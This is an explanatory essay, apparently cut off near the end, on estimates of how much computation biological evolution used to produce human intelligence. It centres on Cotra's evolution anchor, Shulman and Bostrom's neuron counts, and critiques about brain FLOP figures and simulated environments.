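# The compute cost of evolution and what it says about how hard intelligence is to find

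## Why ask what evolution's search for intelligence cost?

The compute cost of evolution is an estimate of how much computation it took for natural selection to produce the human brain. The brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years as animals with nervous systems lived, competed and died, without a designer or a theory of how a brain should work. Several researchers have tried to estimate this computation, often by adding up the computing that all those nervous systems did. They want to know because it bears on how hard intelligence is to make, and on whether its makers have to understand it first.

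Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves thought that they do. In "The Singularity Isn't Near", a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*, they disagreed with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass all human abilities by 2045 (the "singularity" of the title). They argued that faster computers would not be enough. According to passages reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, a page of excerpts and argument maps, somebody also has to write the software, and nobody can do that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition.

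They also argue that such understanding comes more slowly as it advances, because scientists who go deeper into a natural system need more specialised knowledge and more elaborate theories. They named this the complexity brake. Their main example is the brain. A computer chip holds billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution has refined each circuit of the brain separately, so understanding the brain "is getting harder as we learn more", according to a paragraph quoted in Arnold Kling's blog post *The Complexity Brake*.

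AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) sets out Allen's argument in steps. It lists three routes to the software: developing a detailed science of the brain, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen expected none of them to succeed by 2045. He argued that a brain scan is of little use without knowing how the scanned parts behave, and that the complexity that slows neuroscience also slows AI research. AI Impacts' main complaint is that the argument is qualitative. It can't yield a date without measurements of how fast research is progressing and how much progress is still needed.

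Understanding may not be necessary. *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) argues this on the grounds that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. But Allen and Greaves had an answer to scanning, and scanning can only copy a brain that already exists. Evolution is a better counterexample because it produced the brain to be copied.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had argued from evolution decades earlier, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978). He noted that capable brains have evolved more than once. Octopuses and squid evolved large brains and imaging eyes independently of the vertebrates, and birds manage some difficult kinds of learning with brain regions that mammals lack. Moravec concluded that if something exists in nature, designing an equally good version cannot be impossibly difficult. Birds,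 bats and insects likewise showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

Moravec also explains how trial and error could succeed. Suppose a device has 20 parts and each part can take ten forms. Testing every combination takes 10^20 tests. If the builder can settle four parts at a time, testing each group separately, the five groups need only 5 × 10^4 tests, plus some work to fit them together. Moravec gives the general rule without these numbers: effort grows exponentially with the size of each stage, but only linearly with the number of stages. The result will be bulkier and less efficient than the best possible design. He saw the same pattern in life, which went from amino acids to proteins, cells, organs and animals. But this method works only if each stage is worth keeping before the next one exists. If no group of four does anything useful until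 all 20 parts are in place, the builder again has to search all 10^20 combinations.

Moravec put the point more bluntly in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000). He argued that natural intelligence evolved in small steps through a chain of viable organisms, and that robots could follow the same path, which "demands no great theories or insights". He estimated that large computers were gaining as much capacity in a decade as the largest nervous systems had gained in a hundred million years. However, this compares only size, and a larger memory does not by itself produce a mind.

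John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI, had already raised much the same worry as Allen and Greaves. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the ideas of the day would be enough even with a billion times the processing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled McCarthy's view that existing computers were already fast enough and that AI still needed theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly counted as two Newtons and three Einsteins.

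The philosopher David Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument its most compact form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did so, then people can produce AI of at least that level before long.

"Before long" here means within centuries, which is much more cautious than Moravec, who in the 1970s hoped for human equivalence perhaps by the next decade. Chalmers supports the second premise by noting that evolution works without intelligence or forethought, so intelligent people should be able to do what it did much faster. He also notes that the argument could fail if evolution needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck.

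That second premise contains two claims: that minds can arise without anyone understanding them, and that human cleverness would speed up the work. Evolution is good evidence for the first but no evidence for the second, which is the one the complexity brake concerns. So Allen and Greaves could concede that understanding is unnecessary in principle, but insist that people need it to build a mind in much less than half a billion years.

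Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* uses historical data on engines to show that an imagined sceptic of human flight would have been wrong. The sceptic argues that birds took billions of generations of billions of individuals to evolve, so engineers should not expect to be quick. They too might have to breed flying machines, adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes. The same argument might still hold for brains. The best-known estimate of the computation evolution needed to produce them, by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, is about 10^41 arithmetic operations. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* starts from that figure.

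### Natural selection as a search

Natural selection needs individuals that vary, offspring that resemble their parents, and some variants that leave more offspring than others. Aphids, for example, can reproduce without mating, so daughters are near-copies of their mothers. Suppose that 100 aphids in a population of 10,000 have a mutation that makes them quicker to drop off the leaf when a ladybird comes near, and that they leave 10 per cent more surviving daughters than the rest. Each generation then multiplies the ratio of quick droppers to slow ones by 1.1. The ratio starts at 1 to 99 and passes 99 to 1 after 97 generations. If the population stays at 10,000, about 970,000 aphids have lived by then, and nearly all those still alive have the better escape reflex.

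Although no aphid knows why dropping helps, the process has the form of a search. Each aphid is a candidate design, and each life is a test, which computer scientists call a fitness evaluation. The reflex took nearly a million fitness evaluations, not counting the wait for the mutation to appear or the many useful mutations lost by chance while still rare.

A common picture for this is the fitness landscape, a map on which the height of each possible design shows how well it does. Selection moves a population uphill by small steps, and how far it gets depends on the terrain. A long, smooth slope can lead from simple designs to very good ones, but a population on top of a low hill can stay there indefinitely, because every small change makes the design worse. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the difficulty of finding intelligence depends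 on unknown facts about the landscape, such as how well it suits hill-climbing. Moravec's 20 parts raise the same issue.

### Blind search and search without understanding

The aphids' search is blind, in that mutations occur whether or not they will help, and ladybirds do not make the useful mutation any more likely. All of the search's direction comes afterwards, from which aphids survive.

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, instead calculates how to improve the network. A network's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a quantity called the loss measures how badly the network is doing. Gradient descent uses calculus to find the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. With a single weight *x* and a loss of *x*², a network at *x* = 3 has a slope of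 6, and a step of one tenth of the slope takes it to 2.4. A blind search would make a small random change to *x* instead, which would increase the loss about half the time.

So gradient descent is not blind, but it doesn't involve understanding either. The slope gives the direction in which to adjust each weight, without explaining what the weights do together or why the new setting works better. The term "understanding-free search" covers both blind mutation and gradient descent, because both follow results without needing to explain them. People still choose the loss, the data and the layout of the network, and real understanding can enter there. The distinction between blind and understanding-free search matters for the dispute. Showing that blind mutation needs a hopeless amount of compute doesn't show that every method without a theory of the mind does too.

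The two methods are closer relatives than they look. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a very simple form of artificial evolution that works on one network at a time:

1. Calculate the network's loss, *U*.
2. Mutate every weight by adding an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
3. Keep the mutated network if its loss is no higher. If the loss has risen by Δ*U*, keep it with probability e^(−βΔ*U*), where a larger β means a stricter test, and otherwise go back to the old weights.
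4. Repeat from the mutation step.

The mutations are as blind as the aphids'. Yet Whitelam and colleagues proved that when they are very small, the weights *x* move on average according to

d*x*/d*t* = −(βσ²/2) ∇*U*,

where ∇*U* is the slope of the loss. That is the equation of gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. In simulations the match also showed up with mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

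Blind search can therefore follow a gradient that nobody has calculated, but not necessarily efficiently. The equation describes an average over many runs. In any one run, each mutation changes every weight by about σ, while the useful drift per step is of order σ², which is far smaller when σ is small. The proof also does not cover evolution as it happens in nature. Whitelam and colleagues note that schemes with interacting populations, or with mutations that alter a network's layout, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

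### Why count operations as well as lives?

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. The totals are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10^23 is two orders of magnitude more than 10^21. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. Forecasters like the unit because it is concrete. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, Cotra's method treats computing power as a key bottleneck to AI progress, and so as a stand-in for the vaguer question of when advanced AI will arrive.

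Each life is one trial in evolution's search, but the trials differ too much in size for a count of lives to be a good measure. Shulman and Bostrom cite estimates of 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and other prokaryotes alive today, against 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 people. Nearly all the lives counted would therefore belong to organisms with no neurons.

The deeper reason is that testing a brain means running it. There is no general way to tell from a genome how clever an animal will be, so the brain has to grow, learn and act. Shulman and Bostrom observe that fitness evaluation typically takes more compute than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm, and that for intelligence it plausibly requires simulating the brain's development and learning. They therefore prefer to count neurons. A fruit fly has about 10^5 neurons and a human just under 10^11, and the simplest neuron models take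 about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, simulating a fly that lives for a month takes about 3 × 10^14 FLOP, and simulating a person's first thirty years takes about 10^23, several hundred million times as much.

Neither measure replaces the other. The same total in FLOP could come from a few long trials or from many short ones, and many short trials give selection far more candidates to choose among. Shulman and Bostrom also think it plausible that a well-designed test could judge a creature's abilities in far fewer operations than its brain performs in a natural lifetime. If so, the neural computation used in nature's tests overstates how much a test needs.

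### Possible, paid for, and necessary

People who argue about evolution and AI tend to confuse three questions. Can search without understanding produce intelligence? How much compute did it use the one time we know it did? What is the least compute such a search could use?

Evolution's success in producing intelligence doesn't limit how much compute the search might need. Moravec's rule that evolved things are not impossibly difficult to design could hold even if designing them took more compute than anyone could ever obtain, so his hopes for the following decade needed separate support. The sceptic about flying machines makes the opposite mistake, assuming that what took enormous resources in the past always will. Much of what natural selection did was irrelevant to producing intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom mention the contest between immune systems and parasites, surroundings so deadly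 that a capacity to learn had no time to become useful, and reliably lethal mutations that keep occurring. An engineer could avoid much of this, but they could not say how much it would save, perhaps 5 orders of magnitude, perhaps 10 or 25. Savings in that range would reduce Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to somewhere between 10^36 and 10^16, and the fastest supercomputer of the time could do 10^16 in one second.

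Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two uses of the evolutionary argument, and which question about computation matters most depends on the use. The first takes evolution's success as a sign that workable designs for intelligence are not too rare, and leaves engineers free to look for them by any method. Here, the amount of computation evolution took is a rough gauge of how hard the designs were to find. The second proposes running artificial evolution on fast enough computers, so whether it is feasible depends on the least computation that would be needed.

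Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends Cotra's method as a source of bounds on when advanced AI will arrive, and it is sensible to treat evolution's compute as a bound too. If a search succeeded once with a certain amount of compute, the minimum required is no higher. But one success doesn't show that this amount is usually enough. If minds like ours arise on one suitable planet in a trillion, Earth's total leaves out all the searches that failed elsewhere, and a single rerun with the same compute would probably produce no such minds.

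## How much neural computation did evolution use?

The simplest measure of evolution's search is the number of creatures that have lived. In 2004, the computer scientist Eric Baum put this very roughly at between 10^30 and 10^40, according to Shulman and Bostrom. Baum wanted to show that evolution could not have worked by brute force, trying every possible genome. DNA has four letters, so a stretch of *n* letters has 4^*n* possible sequences, which exceeds 10^40 at 67 letters. The human genome has about three billion letters, so almost none of the possible genomes have ever existed.

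Baum's range is so wide partly because it depends on what counts as a creature. About 5 × 10^30 bacteria and other prokaryotes are alive today, which is already above the bottom of his range. If they divided only once a year, three billion years would produce about 10^40 of them, the top of the range. Animals are much rarer. If 10^21 were alive at any time and each lived a month, 600 million years would produce about 7 × 10^30 animals. So most of the creatures in a count like Baum's may have had no neurons.

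### Shulman and Bostrom's neurons

Shulman and Bostrom's count of neurons starts with insects, because insects dominate animal life on land. Their sum goes like this:

1. There are about 10^19 insects. Giving each one the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly makes 10^24 neurons. This is deliberately generous, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand.
2. Copepods (tiny crustaceans), birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals might add a factor of ten, which makes 10^25.
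3. A billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, gives 10^34 neuron-years.
4. Simulating one neuron takes somewhere between 1 and 10^10 FLOP/s, depending on how much detail the simulation includes.

Humans add very little to the total. Before agriculture, there were fewer than 10^7 of them, each with fewer than 10^11 neurons, so together they had less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

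The range in step 4 comes from several kinds of model. The simplest models of a single neuron take about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates the electrical currents across the cell's membrane, takes 1.2 million. Splitting the neuron into many compartments and modelling each one takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more, or about 10^10 FLOP/s. A model that treats whole groups of neurons as units can take 100 to 1,000 times less compute than the simplest single-neuron models, or 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron.

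Shulman and Bostrom then ask how fast a computer would have to be to rerun the billion years in a single year, and answer that it would need between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s. This is a speed. It is easy to mistake for a total, and they themselves later describe the range as pertaining to the number of neural computations in our evolutionary past. Converting it takes two steps:

speed = neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × 10^9

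total = speed × 3.15 × 10^7

The 10^9 squeezes a billion years into one, and 3.15 × 10^7 is the number of seconds in a year.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of neural evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s. The high end matches their inputs of 10^25 neurons at 10^10 FLOP/s each, but the low end looks like a slip. Their least demanding model uses 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives 10^34. With that correction, their inputs imply a total between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The simplest single-neuron models give 3 × 10^44 FLOP.

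The correction strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that even a century of hardware progress at the pace of the time would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and commodity computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that pace, it would take 100 years to reach the 10^31 FLOP/s they printed, which made their conclusion borderline. It would take 120 years to reach the corrected figure of 10^34 FLOP/s, so the conclusion is clearly true.

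### Cotra's nematodes

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, reaches her total with three numbers. (TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) The ancestors of animals split from other complex life about 6 × 10^8 years ago, so she takes the history of neurons to be roughly 10^16 seconds long. She assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, and that an average one performed 10^4 FLOP/s. Multiplying these gives

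10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra calls this the evolution anchor. The 10^4 is her figure for a nematode, a kind of small worm. The best-studied species, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), so her figure works out to a little more than one operation per synapse per second.

Cotra represents half a billion years of animals by a worm because worms are so numerous. Today's nematodes together perform about 10^25 FLOP/s on her figures, slightly more than seven billion people, who perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s at 10^15 FLOP/s each. But there were very few people, or none, for almost the whole period, whereas the number of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed about the same. Averaged over time, the tiny animals should have performed far more computation than people.

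She uses "ancestor" loosely when she calls this worm-like animal the "average ancestor". Her sum covers every animal with neurons, including those on branches that never led to humans, and hardly any of the nematodes alive at a given moment were human ancestors.

At the same 10^15 FLOP/s, a human brain performs 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years (about 10^9 seconds), which Cotra calls the lifetime anchor. The evolution anchor, 10^41 FLOP, is 10^17 times as large. Epoch AI estimates that about 100 billion people have ever lived. Even if all of them had reached the age of 32, their brains would have performed 10^35 FLOP by then, a millionth of the evolution anchor.

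Cotra thinks it about 90 per cent likely that this much computation, or less, would be enough to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. She says 75 per cent would also be defensible, but does not see how anyone could defend 50 or lower. One of her reasons is that computers had already learned some animal skills, such as recognising objects, with vastly less computation than evolution used. She gives the evolution anchor itself a weight of only 10 per cent, because that weight covers only the possibility that the least computation needed is somewhere near the anchor. Most of the remaining weight goes to smaller amounts, and another 10 per cent to the chance that even evolution's total would not be enough.

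She says the estimate is rough, and she spent less time on this hypothesis than on any of her others. She believed that engineers could improve on natural selection in fairly simple ways, which would normally be a reason to centre her forecast below 10^41. She kept it centred at 10^41, partly as what she calls an "easy fudge" for things the calculation leaves out, such as whatever came before true neurons.

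*What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, gives the anchor as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times the 10^41 in Cotra's report. Alexander describes it as the calculations in all the brains of all animals, which is what Cotra's 10^41 measures. Perhaps he confused Cotra's figure with a separate estimate of 10^45 by the forecaster Ege Erdil, which starts from the energy that the whole Earth receives.

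### Why the two estimates agree

Shulman and Bostrom's corrected minimum, 3 × 10^41, is very close to Cotra's 10^41, but the agreement isn't reassuring because their inputs differ in ways that cancel. Cotra's 10^21 nematodes, with the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, have about 3 × 10^23 neurons in total, each performing about 33 FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom have 33 times as many neurons, each performing a thirty-third as many FLOP/s, so both estimates come to 10^25 FLOP/s for the whole living world.

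The totals that match are Cotra's central estimate and the least compute-intensive case that Shulman and Bostrom consider. If Shulman and Bostrom had used their simplest single-neuron models instead, the two totals would differ by more than three orders of magnitude.

### What newer censuses change

Cotra took her count of 10^21 nematodes from Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there?*, which gives a range of 10^20 to 10^22. *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale*, published the year before her report, has a much more careful count. Van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues (2019) counted the worms in 6,759 soil samples from every continent under microscopes, then trained a statistical model to predict the density everywhere else from climate, soil and vegetation. They found about 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes, give or take 15 per cent, in the top 15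 centimetres of soil. Using this number in Cotra's calculation lowers the total to 4 × 10^40. But it leaves out worms in deeper soil and the seabed, and once those are added, her 10^21 looks about right.

Shulman and Bostrom's figure for insects is less well supported. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) combined measurements from about 500 sites and estimated that there are 10^19 soil arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and mites. That estimate could be off by a factor of two either way. Shulman and Bostrom used the same number for insects, but over 95 per cent of soil arthropods are mites and springtails, which are far smaller than fruit flies. There are only about 5 × 10^16 ants.

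Nobody seems to have a good count of the neurons in a mite. A comment on *Small animals have enormous brains for their size*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a mite has at least 302, as many as *C. elegans*, and that 5,800 may be too many. With those limits, mites and springtails have between 3 × 10^21 and 6 × 10^22 neurons in total. Ants, at 250,000 neurons each, add about 10^22. Even allowing for other insects, land arthropods probably have no more than about 10^23 neurons, at most a tenth of Shulman and Bostrom's estimate. The fruit fly's brain has more neurons than they thought, but less than twice as many, which makes no difference here. Researchers at Johns Hopkins counted about 199,000 cells in it, roughly 90 per cent of them neurons, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Fruit Flies and Mosquitos Are ‘Brainier’ Than Most People Suspect*.

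*How many neurons are there?* (Eukaryote Writes Blog, 2017) is the most direct attempt to estimate the number of neurons in all animals. It treats land arthropods as mostly springtail-sized, multiplies nematode densities on land and on the ocean floor by the number of neurons in *C. elegans*, and estimates fish neurons from the total mass of fish. The result is between 3 × 10^23 and 10^24 neurons alive today, split about equally among land arthropods, nematodes and fish. The post also gives a cruder estimate of 10^32 to 10^33 neuron-years for the whole history of life, allowing for changes in the mass of living things over time. This is 10 to 100 times less than the 10^34 implied by Shulman and Bostrom. At the 33 FLOP/s that Cotra's figures imply for a nematode neuron, the estimate would come to between 10^41 and 10^42 FLOP.

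Researchers at the Median Group made a similar model from the mass of animals alive today and the fraction of that mass that is brain. They spent only a couple of hours on it and aimed for a rough order of magnitude. They concluded that no foreseeable amount of compute would be enough to simulate evolution.

### Are worms really enough?

The equal split between arthropods, nematodes and fish is a problem for Cotra's shortcut. She compares the smallest nervous systems with the largest and finds that the smallest dominate, without checking the animals in between. Neurons in larger animals also have far more connections. A *C. elegans* neuron has about 25 synapses. For insects, *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) assumes 1,000 synapses per neuron, each carrying ten signals a second, which comes to 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron. Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s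 for the human brain, spread over nearly 10^11 neurons, also gives roughly 10^4 each. A rate of 10^4 FLOP/s is 300 times what she assigns to a nematode neuron.

At 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, an ant performs 2.5 × 10^9 FLOP/s, and the world's ants together perform about 10^26, ten times as much as all the nematodes. By Eukaryote Writes Blog's figures, the world's fish have between 10^23 and 3 × 10^23 neurons, so they perform between 10^27 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP/s. If fish had sustained that rate for the full 10^16 seconds, the total would be at least 10^43 FLOP, a hundred times the evolution anchor.

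This estimate is less certain than the nematode count. Fish neurons may do less computation than human neurons, and the estimate of how many there are rests on uncertain figures for the mass of fish in the ocean. Fish have existed for most of the period, but ants for only a small part of it. Still, unless fish neurons are much simpler than human ones, Cotra's own figure for the human brain implies that worms don't dominate the total. By her way of counting operations, 10^41 is probably too low.

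### How much does a brain compute?

All these totals depend on how many operations a neuron or a brain performs each second, and estimates of that vary enormously. Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain draws on Joe Carlsmith's review of methods for estimating it. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt note that the estimates in Carlsmith's report range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21, a spread of almost ten orders of magnitude. Cotra's 10^41 doesn't use the human brain figure directly, but her figures for worms and humans both amount to roughly one to ten operations per synapse per second, and if that rate is wrong for humans, it is probably wrong for worms.

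Much of the disagreement is about what to count. One could count the operations a computer would need to do what the brain does, or those it would need to imitate the brain's parts. Imitation takes more computation with every layer of detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists figures for the human brain from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom: 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of neurons that send pulses, 10^22 for one that includes the electrical behaviour within each cell, and 10^25 for one that also includes the chemistry. Their full range was 10^15 to 10^30. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* still describes the requirements as radically uncertain, because nobody knows which details matter.

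Estimates vary widely even for a fruit fly. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* gives 10^9 FLOP/s for simulating the network alone and 1.2 × 10^15 with realistic neurons. Shulman and Bostrom use the Hodgkin-Huxley model's 1.2 million FLOP/s for each realistic neuron, which would give only 1.2 × 10^11 for the same fly. The two realistic-neuron estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand, though both aim at electrical realism.

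The lower figures seem more relevant for measuring evolution's search. A detailed simulation spends most of its operations on reproducing cell biology, much as simulating a pocket calculator's circuits would take far more arithmetic than the calculator does. Selection depends on how the animal behaves. But this argument only works if the simpler models would behave like the animal, and nobody knows whether they would.

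Ahuja and Schmidt tried to avoid counting animals by starting from energy. They estimated how much computation the sunlight Earth has received over a billion years could support if all of it were used as efficiently as a human brain or body uses energy. This should give a ceiling, since most sunlight never powers any computation. Their ceilings are 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10^40 using the whole body's, with best guesses of about 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37, respectively.

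These figures would be a useful check on Cotra's estimate because they are all below 10^41, but the method as described gives a much higher ceiling. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, or 4 × 10^33 over a billion years. A brain that runs on 20 watts and performs 10^15 FLOP/s gets 5 × 10^13 operations from each joule, so the ceiling is 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Reaching 6 × 10^40 requires cutting either the share of sunlight that goes into computing or the brain's assumed speed by a factor of about three million. Without that cut, the ceiling is too high to test Cotra's estimate.

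### Which input matters most?

Each row of the table changes one input to Cotra's calculation and keeps the others fixed. The last column gives the change in orders of magnitude, so +2 means a hundred times more computation.

| Input | Cotra's value | Alternative | New total (FLOP) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of time | 10^16 seconds | A billion years, as in Shulman and Bostrom | 3 × 10^41 | +0.5 |
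| Nematodes alive at once | 10^21 | 4.4 × 10^20, surface soil only (van den Hoogen and colleagues) | 4 × 10^40 | −0.4 |
| Nematodes alive at once | 10^21 | 10^20 to 10^22 (Reducing Suffering) | 10^40 to 10^42 | −1 to +1 |
| Animals included | Nematodes | Add 5 × 10^16 ants (Rosenberg and colleagues) at 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron | 10^42 | +1 |
| Animals included | Nematodes | Add fish (Eukaryote Writes Blog) at 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron | 10^43 to 3 × 10^43 | +2 to +2.5 |
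| Operations per synapse | About 1 per second | Scaled to match Carlsmith's range for the human brain | 10^38 to 7 × 10^47 | −3 to +7 |
| Detail of the neuron model | About 33 FLOP/s per neuron | 1 to 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10^39 to 3 × 10^49 | −1.5 to +8.5 |

The number of worms hardly affects the estimate, and neither does the length of time, as long as the count starts with the first neurons. (Starting much later, on the grounds that most of this history had little to do with intelligence, is a separate argument.) Including larger animals matters more, but the effects in the last two rows are far larger than any above them. Both rows reflect the same uncertainty about how much computing a neuron does, so their ranges should not be added together.

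This also limits how far better field biology could narrow the estimate. Suppose the number of animals is uncertain by one order of magnitude and the operations per animal by three. If the two errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is uncertain by √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2 orders of magnitude. Knowing the exact number of animals would reduce that only to 3.

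## Should the count include bodies, cells and environments?

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP covers only the activity of neurons. Several critics think the total should be larger because brains evolved inside bodies, in a world of weather, food and predators. Whether they are right depends on whether the total is meant to measure the computation that evolution performed or the computation that people would need to repeat evolution on a machine.

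Simulating evolution can take far more computation than evolution itself performed, because a simulation has to calculate physical events that just happened in nature. When an aphid dropped off its leaf, nobody had to calculate where it would land or whether the ladybird would follow, but a computer simulating the scene would. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* draws this distinction and notes that the anchor's critics do not make it explicit.

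### The missing world

According to Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, Jennifer Lin argues in *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022) that rerunning evolution takes three things besides neurons: a complex environment, a range of possible brain designs like the one evolution explored, and bodies with senses and limbs to connect brains to the environment. Given the state of virtual reality, she didn't expect the environment to be a technological obstacle, but she thought that running it could take a significant fraction of the total compute, though she gave no figure.

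A separate problem is that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that contains something like the brain and is still small enough to search. If the set leaves out whatever makes brains work, more compute won't help. One reader of Lin's review thought Lin and Cotra disagreed because their intuitions differed. Lin seemed to put the probability of this problem at about 50 per cent and Cotra at about 10, while the reader thought even 5 was generous.

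Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), focuses on the environment. He points out that running AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, requires computing the state of the board as well as the activity of the neural network. The board takes almost no computation, but a world that could produce intelligent life might take a great deal. The worlds he suggests range from a simple one like the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, to a whole Earth with a complex atmosphere.

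Ahuja and Schmidt estimated that running the hardware for Minecraft or for one global weather model for a billion years would take 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, respectively. Even the larger figure is only a few trillionths of 10^41. It is also too high, because the weather model needed about 4 × 10^16 FLOP to simulate one day, which comes to about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP for a billion years. Neither example settles much, since a single Minecraft world has room for very few of the 10^21 animals in Cotra's sum, and a weather model has no animals or food.

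The amount of extra computation matters more than whether there is any. Misha Yagudin said, in a conversation that Sempere reports, that an extra 10 per cent would be within the model's precision, but a factor of ten would be a mistake and a factor of 10^10 a disaster.

### A graphics card for every patch of ground

One commenter on Sempere's post argued that the environment would fit within Cotra's estimate. The neurons in her estimate perform 10^25 FLOP/s, so another 4 × 10^24 for the environment would raise the total by only 40 per cent, to 1.4 × 10^41 FLOP. Spread over the Earth's surface of about 5 × 10^14 square metres, the environment's share is 8 × 10^9 FLOP/s per square metre, or nearly 10^12 for each patch of 10 by 10 metres. The commenter compared this to a high-end graphics card and thought it was probably enough for detailed physics. A smaller planet would need less, and so would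 a simulation that used most of its compute near the animals.

On Cotra's figures, each patch would contain about 200 million nematodes, which leaves only 4,000 FLOP/s to simulate each worm's body and surroundings. The commenter made a similar calculation and found that giving every worm 10^11 FLOP/s, roughly a modest graphics card each, would add seven orders of magnitude. That would bring the total to 10^48 FLOP over the whole period. The commenter didn't think worms mattered much and preferred to divide the compute among ten billion human-sized creatures, which would get about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each. That may be reasonable for a rerun of evolution, but by the same reasoning, most of the animals counted in the original 10^41 FLOP don't matter much either.

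Other people in the discussion raised problems that an average per patch conceals:

- Animals and objects move between patches, so the computers have to exchange information constantly.
- Saving compute on empty areas is hard to reconcile with a consistent world. A burrow must still be there when its owner returns, which takes memory.
- Animals that act on one another have to be simulated in step, which makes it harder to divide the work. The commenter conceded that delays in communication could stretch the run to decades even if the total FLOP were affordable.
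- Organisms also solve problems without neurons, as immune systems do. Leaving these out of the brain count makes them part of the environment, which then has to include far more than physics.

Cotra considered the compute needed to run environments and thought that models would probably need more. In the video games that researchers used for training, the game and the agent playing it took roughly similar amounts of compute, and she expected agents to grow faster than games. Her guess is reasonable for AI training, but games take little compute partly because their designers leave out nearly everything. It is therefore weak evidence about the compute needed to simulate a world in which millions of species evolve together.

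Simple simulated worlds can produce complicated organs. MIT's *A “scientific sandbox” lets researchers explore the evolution of vision systems* describes simulations in which agents that had to tell objects apart were more likely to evolve camera-type eyes. But a human brain is much more complicated than an eye, and nobody knows how much more detail a simulation would need to evolve one.

Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to define the least detailed world that would be enough for intelligence to evolve, then gave up. They considered including only what human senses can detect, but that would leave out microbes, which affected human evolution. They also noticed that guessing at a hypothetical minimal world defeats the purpose of the anchor, which is appealing because it measures something that happened.

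### Simulating every molecule

The blogger Meandering Moose avoids choosing what to leave out. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that neural computation deserves special treatment when a person learns, because each operation can improve the state of the brain. Evolution changes DNA instead. An animal's thoughts affect the next generation's DNA only through the animal's survival and reproduction, and so do its heart and its gut. The post concludes that neurons have no "privileged position" in evolution, and that a true upper bound has to include molecules:

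Bodies, cells and environments can be included in the estimate by counting atoms. Assuming 10^28 atoms per person and 10^10 people, and multiplying by 10^6 to include other life and the environment, gives 10^44 atoms. Simulating them at 1 FLOP/s per atom for 10^16 seconds would take 10^60 FLOP.

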